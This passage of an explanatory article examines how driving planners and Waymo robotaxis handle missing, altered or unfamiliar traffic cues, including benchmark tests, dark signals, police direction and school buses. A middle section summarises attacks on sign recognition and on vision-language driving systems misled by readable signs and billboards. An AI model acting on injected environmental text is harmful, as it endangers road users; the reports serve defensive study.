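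A developer who tracked only collisions would probably notice a planner that ignored give-way signs well before one that ignored one-way signs. Across the eight planners and a ninth that Smirnova and colleagues trained on the signs, those with fewer collisions generally had higher joint scores (a rank correlation of −0.93), but in the routing scenes the correlation was close to zero.

### Learning the signs from examples

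To produce good examples, the researchers added hand-written constraints to each planner, such as hard braking before a stop line. These rule-following versions scored between 64.3% and 80.0%. The researchers ran them on 23,200 training scenes, discarded every drive that broke the rule or failed to arrive, and kept up to two of the best remaining drives per scene.

Retraining PlanT 2.0, the planner that swerved for a construction site in the opposite lane, on about 29,000 of these drives raised its joint score from 5.9% to 72.3%. The gain was largest in the obstacle scenes, where its score rose from 0.7% to 90.8%. The retrained planner also scored 96.2% on speed, but only 57.2% on priority and 58.4% on routing.

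The retrained planner also had new inputs. It received each sign's type directly, instead of having to recognise it in an image, and a memory of the sign currently in force, so that a speed limit would still apply after the car had passed the sign. The improvement therefore came from better information as well as better examples.

In most of the remaining failures, the planner obeyed the sign but never reached the destination. This happened in 24.7% of test drives, while the planner broke the sign's rule in 3.4%. It did worst at crosswalks and roundabouts, where it had to respond to other people's movements and complied about 81% of the time.

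These results show that a planner can learn to obey signs by imitation, without being given the reasons for them. The drives it copied came from planners that braked because a constraint required it.

### Hiding what the signs mean

The removal test left only anonymous plates in the scene and deleted the sign from the planner's memory. Compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%, and the joint score across the 580 scenes fell from 72.8% to 15.4%.

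| Group | Scenes | Joint score, sign known | Joint score, sign hidden | Compliance, sign known | Compliance, sign hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 120 | 55.5% | 12.6% | 71.4% | 18.5% |
| Speed | 80 | 96.3% | 17.5% | 98.8% | 18.8% |
| Obstacle | 160 | 83.8% | 5.6% | 89.4% | 11.9% |
| Routing | 220 | 65.6% | 23.4% | 98.2% | 50.9% |

The one exception, 100% compliance at crosswalks, comes from only 20 scenes. Crosswalk compliance in the full test was about 81%, so the 100% result doesn't show that the planner yields reliably.

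The crosswalks also inflate the priority group's compliance rate. The planner complied in about 22 of the 120 scenes (18.5%), and 20 of those 22 were crosswalks. At the other junctions and roundabouts, it complied in only about 2 of 100 scenes, although the conflicting traffic was still there. The Tartu policy, which made no use of stop lines, usually waited when another car was coming. The retrained planner's giving way seems to have depended much more on the sign.

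In the routing scenes, compliance remained above 50%, but the joint score was less than half of that. Some of the compliant cars probably crashed or got stuck before they could break the rule. Others took the longer, legal road even though the anonymous plate didn't identify the sign. They may have been repeating a pattern from training, since every training example on such a map ended with the car avoiding the forbidden road, and the plate still marked the place.

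With the signs known, the planner complied less often in these 580 scenes than in the full test, where its compliance rate was 96.6%. The gap is too large to be chance, so the two tests may have counted violations differently. The gap doesn't affect the comparison between known and hidden signs, which used the same scenes.

### Which rules a driver could work out

Smirnova and colleagues conclude that the planner's compliance depends on knowing the signs, and the size of the drop in compliance supports their conclusion. Whether the planner should have been able to comply without the signs is a separate question, and the answer depends on the rule.

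Traffic law makes a related distinction between rules that require a sign and rules that don't. Under the Kansas Legislature's *Official traffic-control devices; required obedience; placement; presumptions* (2023), the state can't enforce a rule that requires a sign if the sign was out of position or too hard for "an ordinarily observant person" to read, but other rules still apply. Phoenix's municipal code has a similar clause. A Kansas driver who entered a one-way street after its only sign had fallen would probably have a defence, but TrafficSignBench would record a violation.

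Researchers can measure how much the surroundings reveal about a missing sign. Zourlidou, Golze and Sester (2022), in *Traffic Regulation Recognition using Crowd-Sensed GPS and Map Data*, trained a classifier to work out how each approach to a junction was controlled, without any information about signs or signals. The options were traffic lights, no control, and either a priority sign (in Hannover) or a stop sign (in Chicago).

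| Evidence | Hannover | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the approach alone | 61% | 73% |
| Map of the whole junction | 87% | 85% |
| Recorded movements of other drivers | 85% | 78% |
| Whole junction and other drivers | 94% | 93% |

Junction control is therefore fairly predictable, because authorities tend to put the same kind of control on the same kind of road. But even with all the evidence, the Chicago classifier recognised only 83% of the stop signs, so a car that relied on it would miss about one in six. The classifier also used the movements of drivers who could see the signs. If a stop sign fell, later drivers might behave differently, and their movements would become less reliable evidence when a car needed them to infer the missing sign.

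Simple knowledge about traffic rules improved such guesses. A follow-up, *Recognition of Intersection Traffic Regulations from Crowdsourced Data* (2022), added checks such as "if one approach has traffic lights, they all do". The checks raised accuracy by one to three percentage points and let the system infer the rules for approaches where it had no recorded drives.

Drivers can also partly infer a suitable speed from the road's appearance. *Self-Explaining Roads* reports a study in which 462 Dutch drivers looked at pictures of roads and said how fast they would go. They chose higher speeds where there was a centre line, and lower speeds in towns where the road had a painted bicycle lane. Seeing a picture for a fifth of a second worked nearly as well as seeing it for a second and a half. Road designers use this effect to lay out streets that prompt the behaviour the rules require.

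Sometimes the layout misleads people too. A review of the psychology behind this idea, also called *Self-explaining roads*, describes two Dutch roads that look alike. One is a motorway with no crossing traffic, while the other has traffic lights, stopped vehicles and cyclists crossing. Drivers put both in the same category and behave the same way on them, so without signs even an experienced driver may not expect the cyclists.

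By this standard, much of the fall in the speed scenes was unavoidable. A planner may be able to tell that a street calls for slow driving, but not whether the missing sign set the limit at 30 or 40. An unmarked one-way street poses the same problem. Driving out in front of a convoy is harder to excuse. The obstacle group, which had the lowest compliance, contains both kinds of rule, because a planner can detect something blocking its lane but may have no way to recognise an unmarked bus lane.

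### A test that separates ignorance from misunderstanding

A fairer removal test would begin by asking what anyone could know. Researchers could show the scenes without signs to experienced drivers, or to a classifier like the one used by Zourlidou and colleagues, and record how often they choose the lawful action. Let *r* be that rate, *c* the tested policy's rate in the same scenes, and *b* the rate for a simple policy that always does what is most common on the road. The share of the recoverable compliance that the tested policy achieves is then

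(*c* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*).

If experienced drivers comply in 90% of the scenes, the simple policy in 20% and the tested policy in 60%, the tested policy closes 40/70, or 57%, of the gap between the other two. At an unmarked one-way street, experienced drivers would comply about as often as the simple policy (*r* ≈ *b*). Researchers should leave such scenes out of this calculation because there is no gap to close. They could use them to test caution, by checking whether the car slows down or looks for other evidence when it detects a sign plate it can't identify.

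The test should also remove the remaining cues one at a time. If a policy still yields at a crosswalk without a sign, researchers could delete the markings, then the pedestrians. If every TrafficSignBench scene had both markings and pedestrians, a policy that stops for markings even on an empty road would have scored 100%, and so would one that stops only for people.

The test also needs a control, because a planner may react to any change in its input. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) included one when they tested six driving policies. They took 246 street scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path and made two copies of each, one with the pedestrian edited out and one with the lighting changed to resemble night. The lighting should not have affected the correct path, yet in 77–96% of scenes, depending on the policy, changing it altered the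 plan at least as much as removing the pedestrian did.

The car was standing still in most of these recordings, so Yang and colleagues also told the policies that it was moving at 4 or 8 m/s. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of that person. The pedestrian's presence moved the path by at least half a metre and left at least half a metre more room in only 15 of those cases (1.9%).

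That figure is alarming, but all except 53 of the cases used an artificial speed, and the policies never carried out their plans, so some might have braked a moment later. The result is still a reason not to assume that a visible hazard will make up for a missing sign. The planner in TrafficSignBench received pedestrians as items in a list, whereas a policy that works from camera images has to find them first and then give them enough weight.

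### Signs that someone has altered

A policy gets no information from a missing sign and false information from an altered one. In the best-known early demonstration of altered signs, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A network trained to classify signs misidentified it in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the network classified it as a speed limit sign.

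*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) appeared within months as a reply. It showed that the stickers that misled the classifier did not mislead the detectors. Unlike a classifier, which only has to name a sign in an image, a detector also has to find the sign in the street.

Technicians at the security firm McAfee also fooled a commercial system. They used a piece of tape to make a Tesla read a 35 mph limit as 85, and its cruise control sped up (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*). The cars were 2016 models with a camera system that Tesla had stopped using that year, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. A policy with some grasp of what speed limits are for could catch this error, since few streets built for 35 mph look suitable for 85. A sign altered from 35 to 45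 would be much harder to catch this way.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) took published methods for hiding signs from neural networks and tried them on four recent car models from top-selling brands. Of 30 combinations of method, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two worked every time, but both affected only stop sign detection in the same car. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. The tests covered driver assistance systems in daylight at 5 mph, so they don't show how a robotaxi would react in traffic.

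One likely reason for the failures is that the cars keep signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there until they had passed its position.

Such a memory makes missed signs rarer and false signs more common. Suppose a car looks at a real sign ten times as it approaches, and has a 90% chance of missing it on each look because of dirt or damage. If the looks are independent, the car has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of missing the sign all ten times, so it will register the sign 65% of the time. But if there is no sign, and each look has a 10% chance of mistaking something else for one, the car will also register a false sign 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that memory protects a car better against hidden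 signs than against false ones.

### When the car can read

Driving systems that include a vision-language model can read any text in view, which a conventional sign detector can't. This helps with unusual notices, but it also lets words with no legal force affect the car. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such systems with misleading but readable signs. The signs changed the decisions of DriveLM, a system that answers questions about a scene before it acts, in up to 81.8% of trials. On a small robot vehicle, the rate reached at least 87%.

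Not every sign worked. In one scene, someone held up a sign with an instruction to proceed while pedestrians were crossing, and DriveLM correctly decided to stop, but a different version of the sign made it go. Burbano and colleagues ran that example with GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the success rates may not carry over to current systems.

The problem persisted in 2026. In an example from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model instructed to drive ahead passes a billboard that reads "turn right" and turns right. In another scene, it drives past a sign saying that the road is closed. The paper's proposed safeguard judges whether text is relevant before the model acts on it, and it correctly ignored the billboard. These are single illustrations, but *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable devices, found a similar weakness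 across 12 vision-language models, which had trouble telling text in the surroundings from what the user wanted.

The model in the first example could read both texts but misjudged their authority, since a closure sign can direct traffic and an advertisement can't. A policy that responds only to a fixed list of signs would have ignored the billboard without understanding anything. The ability to reason about language therefore doesn't automatically make a car more robust, and can give it new ways to fail.

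Deciding which signs have authority is also complicated. Kansas law presumes that a sign is official if its position roughly meets the legal requirements, unless evidence shows otherwise. A driver is supposed to obey an unfamiliar sign in the right place, so a car that ignored every unusual sign would break this rule at many roadworks.

### Maps and memories as a backup

A map that records traffic rules can protect a car when a sign is missing or altered. If a stop sign has fallen, the map still contains the stop. If the camera reads 85 where the map lists 35, the mismatch is a reason to doubt the reading. The removal test deleted both the sign and the planner's memory of it, so it was harsher than losing one sign would be for a car with a good map.

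Public maps are often too sparse for this purpose. Zourlidou and colleagues found that OpenStreetMap gave the type of control for only five of 50 junctions in a busy central area of a north German city. Driving companies can make more detailed maps. According to Deep Paper, which summarises research on driving rules, most automated systems take the rules for each lane from maps prepared in advance. These maps can be out of date and may not include temporary signs. *Recognition of Intersection Traffic Regulations from Crowdsourced Data* cites an estimate that up to 15% of roads change each year.

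How much a car should rely on its map depends on the map's age. Suppose 0.5% of stop signs are down or hidden at any time, and the authorities permanently remove 2% each year. A car reaches a junction where its map shows a stop sign, but its camera, which never misses a visible sign, finds none. If the map is a week old, the chance that the authorities have removed the sign since then is about 0.04%, so the probability that the stop is still in force is 0.5 / 0.54, or about 93%. If the map is a year old, the probability is 0.5 / 2.5, or 20%.

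Stopping may be sensible even at 20%, because an unnecessary stop usually does little harm. This suggests a simple policy of following whichever source is stricter when the two disagree. The car would then stop if either the map or the camera showed a stop sign, and obey the lower of two speed limits. It would also obey new restrictions missing from the map, such as a closed freeway ramp, if it detected the signs, which robotaxis have sometimes failed to do.

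A memory of signs has a similar weakness when signs are temporary. A worker may hold up a stop sign and then lower it to let traffic through. A car that keeps a sign in memory until it has passed it, as three of the four commercial cars did, could still try to obey the stop sign after the worker lowers it. Failed traffic lights are easier to recognise because the dark lamps remain in view.

Following the stricter source also fails when rules coordinate traffic. Suppose a city reverses a one-way street. The map permits only eastbound traffic and the new sign permits only westbound traffic, so a car that obeyed both could not use the street. If it trusted the map alone, it would drive into oncoming traffic. A car that represented the rule's purpose, which is to get everyone to travel in the same direction, could also use the direction of other cars as evidence of which way to go.

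## Robotaxis at dark signals and under police direction

A failed traffic light is in some ways an easier test than a fallen sign, because California drivers can treat the junction as an all-way stop. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco meant that Waymo's robotaxis met failed lights at thousands of junctions in one day. They had the all-way-stop rule and mostly followed it, but so many stopped and didn't move on that the company suspended its service. In two other failures, which came to light in November 2026, police officers were directing traffic and the cars moved when they should have waited.

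### The blackout

A substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune reported. Signals went dark along major roads, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city at the time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), though it is unclear how many were on the road.

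Some robotaxis stopped at dark signals with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of the junction, and drivers had to swerve around them. A Mission District resident found five crowding one junction. Waymo paused the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. Tow truck operators spent hours removing cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that Waymos had blocked some emergency vehicles and that he had phoned the company's chief executive to get them off the road.

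Three days after the outage, Waymo explained the delays in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, treating them as four-way stops. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm its choice before it crosses. The outage caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

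Seven thousand crossings are good evidence that the cars could apply the rule. But they don't establish a success rate, because Waymo did not publish how many crossings were delayed or how long the cars waited.

### How a known rule led to blocked junctions

Remote assistance staff answer a car's requests for help without steering it. According to Axios, a car automatically contacts the remote team when its confidence in what to do is low, someone replies with the safest action, and the car usually proceeds. At a dark signal, then, the car detects that the lamps are off and selects the four-way stop rule, but its confidence is too low to act on the rule, so it sends a request and waits. On a normal day, the reply comes quickly and the wait does little harm.

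A simplified example shows how the same procedure can fail in a large outage. Suppose 300 robotaxis are driving in the affected area. Each reaches a dark signal every three minutes and requests confirmation at one in ten, so the fleet sends ten requests a minute. If the staff can answer only five a minute, the queue grows until half the cars are in it. The 150 cars still moving then send five requests a minute, which the staff can just handle, but each new request waits 30 minutes. In a small outage, 20 cars driving the same way would send fewer than one request a minute, and almost none would wait.

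Real queues can be worse than this because robotaxis can block one another. Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed this happening in images of the blackout. Answering requests in the order they arrive may then do little to clear the jam, because the request from the car at the front may be far down the list. Smith suspects that the industry generally manages such requests poorly, and that treating each car as independent makes this kind of gridlock hard to clear.

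Waymo's account mentions only the backlog, but there are other possible explanations. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, and several experts told Axios they suspected that the cars had lost contact with the remote staff. Smith raised the possibility that the staff could reach the cars but the cars' software rejected their recommendations. A backlog and a patchy network could easily have occurred together, and an observer on the street could not have told which one was affecting a car.

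On any of these explanations, the cars treated waiting as the safe choice, which it often isn't at a four-way stop. The rule exists to let drivers from every direction share the junction by taking turns, so other drivers expect a stopped car to go when its turn comes. A car that stays for ten minutes disrupts that order and may block a fire engine. Representing this purpose could have led a policy to count a long wait as a failure, and perhaps to pull over to the kerb while it waited for an answer. Designers could have achieved the same result by simply penalising the policy heavily enough for blocking a lane.

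### Whose failure it was

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Missy Cummings, a former adviser at the US vehicle safety regulator, disputed that the event was unusual, telling Axios that "California loses power all the time."

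Koopman's diagnosis fits Waymo's account, but the line between software and operations is less clear than it suggests. The car's software determines whether the car asks for help at a dark signal and where it stands while it waits. Smith argues that this behavior affects how the whole system should be classified. Under the industry's standard scale, a level 4 system must be able to reach a safe condition without human help, whereas a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith had written before the blackout that a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not. For several years, Smith has pressed for the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe condition.

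Waymo replied that the utility's infrastructure failure was significant, that the company was committed to adapting its technology to such events, and that it had coordinated closely with city officials throughout. Mayor Lurie credited the company with responding well once the city had raised the problem, but he wanted it to be more proactive and to set up a direct line of communication.

### Telling the cars about the outage

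Waymo began sending its fleet information about regional outages so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively", but it did not announce a new rule for dark signals. It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders.

Knowing about an outage can greatly change how much a robotaxi should trust what it sees, even when the rule stays the same. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 10,000 is dark, and that glare or a perception error makes one working signal in 1,000 look dark. A signal that looks dark then has only about a 9% chance of being dark, so asking a person is sensible. In a district without power, where nine signals in ten are dark, a signal that looks dark really is dark more than 99.9% of the time.

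The substation fire caused all the signals to go dark. A policy that treats each junction separately will be as uncertain at the twentieth dark signal as it was at the first. A human driver infers that the power is out after a block or two, from the unlit shops as much as from the signals. Waymo's update gives the cars this information directly, which is probably quicker and more reliable than having each car infer it, but it depends on someone having noticed the outage and on a working connection to the car.

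### An officer out of sight

During a long outage, police officers often direct traffic in place of the signals, and cars have to follow their gestures. Waymo's cars had seemed able to do this for some time. *Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test* (Hawkins, 2024) reported on an independent evaluation that found they could detect emergency vehicles and respond to traffic officers' hand signals.

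On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall over junctions where people direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which one of its cars obeyed an officer who was then briefly blocked from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the problem as cars failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The remedy was a software update, which Waymo had finished installing on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

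A red light stays lit for as long as drivers must wait, so a policy can safely base its response on what it sees at each moment. A police officer, however, may raise a hand for two seconds and then turn to wave another stream of traffic through. Drivers must still wait after the hand comes down, or if a truck passes between them and the officer. A policy that had learned "stop while an officer is signalling stop" would behave correctly in most encounters, but in these cases it would set off too early.

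The simplest fix is memory, which three of the four commercial cars in Wang and colleagues' tests had for signs. But an officer's command has no fixed place on the road where it ends. Suppose officers hold a line of traffic for 30 seconds on average and are equally likely to release it at any moment. If a car loses sight of the officer for three seconds, the command still has a 90% chance of being in force. After two minutes the chance is only about 2%, and a car that keeps waiting is probably holding everyone up. Between those times, the car needs other evidence, such as whether cars from the side street are still crossing or whether the officer has left.

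A driver who understands why the officer is there has another reason to be careful. Officers stop one stream of traffic to send another across its path. Drivers in the second stream have been told to go and may not look, so an empty junction is weak evidence that it is safe to enter.

A collision in Austin, Texas, in May 2026 shows how a robotaxi can crash at a junction under police direction. According to Waymo's account to the regulator, copied online in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), police officers were directing traffic when the Waymo reached the junction. It stopped, waited for the cross traffic to clear and drove in. An officer then directed another car into the junction from the side. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the two collided, with the robotaxi moving at 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, and tow trucks removed both vehicles.

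It is unclear whether this collision led to the recall. In its account, Waymo does not mention an obstruction or specify whether an officer had signalled to its car. The car's behaviour would have been reasonable at a four-way stop, where drivers may go when it is their turn and the junction is clear, but when officers are directing traffic, a gap does not entitle a driver to go.

### A traffic break on Interstate 280

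The other police incident took place on a freeway just south of San Francisco in early November 2026. California Highway Patrol officers had stopped northbound traffic so that debris could be cleared from the road. A Waymo reached the stopped cars and tried to get past them, according to a passenger's video described in Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. It edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and paused. The officers closed the gap, and it returned to the queue. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. Nobody was hurt, but *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) links the incident to the state's ban on Waymo's freeway driving a few days later.

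The manoeuvre is called a traffic break. One or more patrol cars join the freeway, switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that this usually opens a stretch of empty road where crews can remove debris or clear a crash. Sometimes it just slows drivers down before they reach an accident around a blind bend. Police give the instruction through the patrol cars' movements, without a sign or an officer gesturing in the road.

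During a traffic break, a planner that treats patrol cars only as obstacles would tend to go around them, because the road beyond is empty. A driver who guesses that police have cleared the road for someone would stay back, because that person may be standing on it out of sight. The ban on passing a car stopped at a crosswalk similarly protects people a driver may not see. Hogan thinks a Waymo that got through would probably have avoided hitting anyone, but points out that workers would have believed the road was closed.

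Hogan's own first encounter with a traffic break suggests that a driving policy could handle one without being taught its purpose. Hogan had recently moved to California, did not know what the patrol cars were doing and was "plenty confused", but slowed down and stayed behind them. A general reluctance to overtake police cars with flashing lights was enough. The Waymo on Interstate 280 had an even simpler cue, because the human drivers around it had all stopped, and a policy that copied them would have stayed in line. Now that engineers have seen the problem, they can also add a rule against passing patrol cars that are blocking the lanes. Hogan expects progress to come this way, through successive recalls.

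Such a rule doesn't cover the next unfamiliar instruction. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if police divert it onto a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive. If the car obeyed every confident gesture, any prankster could control it, much as readable signs with no legal force misled the systems that Burbano and colleagues tested. But if it ignored everyone without a uniform, it would wrongly ignore a bystander at a crash who is warning drivers to stop. In the bystander's case, it helps to ask what the person is trying to prevent.

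### What remote advice can catch

The three kinds of failure differ in what happened to the cue, and each might be fixed without the policy having to represent the purpose of a traffic rule.

| | Dark signal | Hidden officer | Traffic break |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue | Missing, because the lamps were off | Lapsed from view while the order still applied | Present, but in an unfamiliar form |
| What the car did | Stopped, and sometimes stayed too long | Obeyed, then moved too soon | Tried to pass, then gave up |
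| What the purpose would add | Other drivers expect the car to take its turn | The officer may be sending traffic across its path | People may be working on the empty road ahead |
| A remedy without the purpose | Outage alerts and fewer requests | A memory for commands | A rule against passing patrol cars that block the road |

Remote assistance, in which a person interprets a scene that the car's software can't, does not reliably cover all three. Someone watching the car's cameras on Interstate 280 could have recognised the traffic break at once, but remote assistance helps only when the software registers uncertainty, the connection works and there is time for an answer. An officer may be out of view for just a few seconds, and a car that treats the clear junction as permission to go will not request help.

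If cars requested help more often, more of these errors would be caught, but there would be more waiting and longer queues. Reducing requests, as Waymo did after the blackout, has the opposite effect. In a large outage, police are most likely to be directing traffic at the same signals that cars should now cross more decisively, as they were in San Francisco. An outage alert should therefore raise the probability a car assigns to the signal being dark, but not to the junction being a four-way stop. The car still has to check for an officer and keep track of one it can no longer see.

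## School buses and freeway work zones

A car can detect a reason to stop and still drive on. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped for school buses and then passed them while the stop arms were still out. In spring 2026, others drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo says the school bus failures, and at least some of the freeway ones, happened because the cars prioritised the wrong consideration.

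### How a courtesy led to a violation

Waymo explained the school bus failures in a recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers the company's fifth-generation automated driving system in 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lamps were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

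The earliest case Waymo knows of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on before the bus's stop arm had folded. In October, engineers looking into a rise in such events found the cause. On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and it installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. The company knows of 12 citations related to the behaviour, all from 25 September to 14 November. It knows of no collisions related to it.

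With the remedy's new software, a car no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying still for a school bus with flashing lamps or an extended arm. Waymo says the update also improved behaviour around school buses in other ways, but does not list them or mention any correction to the predictions.

The feature that caused the trouble predated the August release. An example with invented numbers shows how a bad ranking can stay hidden. Suppose a car receives a penalty of 10 for impeding a priority vehicle and 4 for leaving a school bus too early. If the old prediction method predicts a 10% chance of impeding the bus, waiting has an expected penalty of 1, below the 4 for leaving, so the car stays. If the new method predicts a 60% chance, waiting has an expected penalty of 6, so the car goes. The penalties are the same in both cases, but tests with the old method would not have revealed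 that they were badly set, and a test of the new method's average accuracy might not have either.

### A bus that is not trying to leave

NHTSA opened its investigation because of a video from Atlanta, also from 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the Waymo came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then swung right to avoid the front corner of the bus, turned left across the front, and drove down the whole left side past the stop arm. It passed close to students getting off and went around the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper so that children walk where the bus driver can see them. NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

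Atlanta's schools recorded six violations, and AJC (2025) obtained videos of them. In at least three, a Waymo crossed a double yellow line to get around a bus. In the others, it slowed or stopped briefly and then continued.

A school bus with its arm out is waiting for children, so a car standing in front of it is not holding it up. A policy that represented the arm's purpose could have used it as evidence of what the bus would do next and corrected its prediction. The chance that the bus would try to move off would be close to zero until the children were clear, leaving no conflict to rank.

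Waymo's explanation also covers cars that the software classified as impeding another priority vehicle. That conflict can be real, since someone may be harmed if an ambulance is stuck behind a car waiting for a school bus. A policy could use the purposes of both rules to identify what is at stake on each side, but someone would still have to decide how many seconds of an ambulance's time are worth a given risk to a child. Waymo's new ranking avoids that calculation by keeping the car where it is, which also agrees with the California statute requiring drivers to wait until the signals stop.

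Waymo pointed out in its filing that its cars' pedestrian-detection sensors kept working while the cars passed the buses. This is a reasonable point about children in plain view, but the stop arm mainly matters for children hidden by the bus. The cars also did not always wait for visible children. In one of the Austin incidents, a Waymo stopped briefly and then proceeded while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

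### Violations after the fix

Austin's school district kept the most detailed public count, because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. It had documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles by 24 November 2025. That day, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it planned a recall and whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Waymo decided on the recall eight days later, but it refused to halt operations, according to the district's police, quoted in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

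By then all the cars had the new software, but the violations continued. The Washington Times (2025) reported that school officials had identified at least three after 17 November. The district's total reached 23 in January 2026, according to Education Week (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another on 25 March, when a bus was loading children.

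On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had fixed the defect. It did so because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). A recall query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

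Even if most of the incidents came after the fix, the weekly rate may have fallen, because the two periods differ so much in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks. The query came almost a year after the fix, a period with perhaps 35 weeks of school. If there had been 20 incidents before the fix and 21 after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by almost three-quarters. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so nobody outside the agency and the company can work out the real rate. Waymo's reply is also inconclusive, because a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it and somebody follows up, and the months since March include the summer holidays.

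The counts show that violations continued after the fix, and they suggest that the ranking was not the only cause. The Austin district had issued 20 citations by 5 December, according to The Washington Times, but Waymo linked only 12 to the behaviour in the recall. At least eight had some other cause, came too late for Waymo's analysis, or had not yet been matched to that behaviour.

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

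One of the later violations certainly involved something else. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and has no power to regulate, used video to reconstruct what happened next.

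An empty Waymo approaching the school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. The road had no central divider, so drivers in both directions had to wait, but three cars going the same way as the bus passed it. The Waymo then sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane next to the Waymo. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed, and there was no crash.

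The car had stopped correctly and sent a question about the right feature of the scene. A person gave the wrong answer, and the preliminary findings do not explain why. A corrected ranking could not have prevented this violation, because once the car accepted the answer, it treated the scene as having no school bus to wait for.

The car could have treated the answer as evidence instead of a final decision. Suppose it was 95% sure that the signals were active, and that staff give a wrong answer to such questions 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still about 28%. If a child crosses at 30% of such buses, as in the earlier example, the chance of a crossing child is about 8%, well above the 1% or so at which stopping becomes worthwhile, so the car should wait or ask again. If it was only 50% sure at first, the same answer lowers the chance of a crossing child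 to 0.6%, and driving on is reasonable.

A different question might also have helped. The car's question was about the signals, which determine whether the legal duty applies. If the question had been whether children might be about to cross, the agent would have had a reason to look at the kerb, where students were boarding. Asking that would build the rule's purpose into the procedure without requiring the driving policy to represent it.

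The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for this or the other Austin incidents. Koopman, the safety researcher who criticised Waymo's handling of the blackout, writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall did not fully solve the problem, and expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Closed ramps and coned-off lanes

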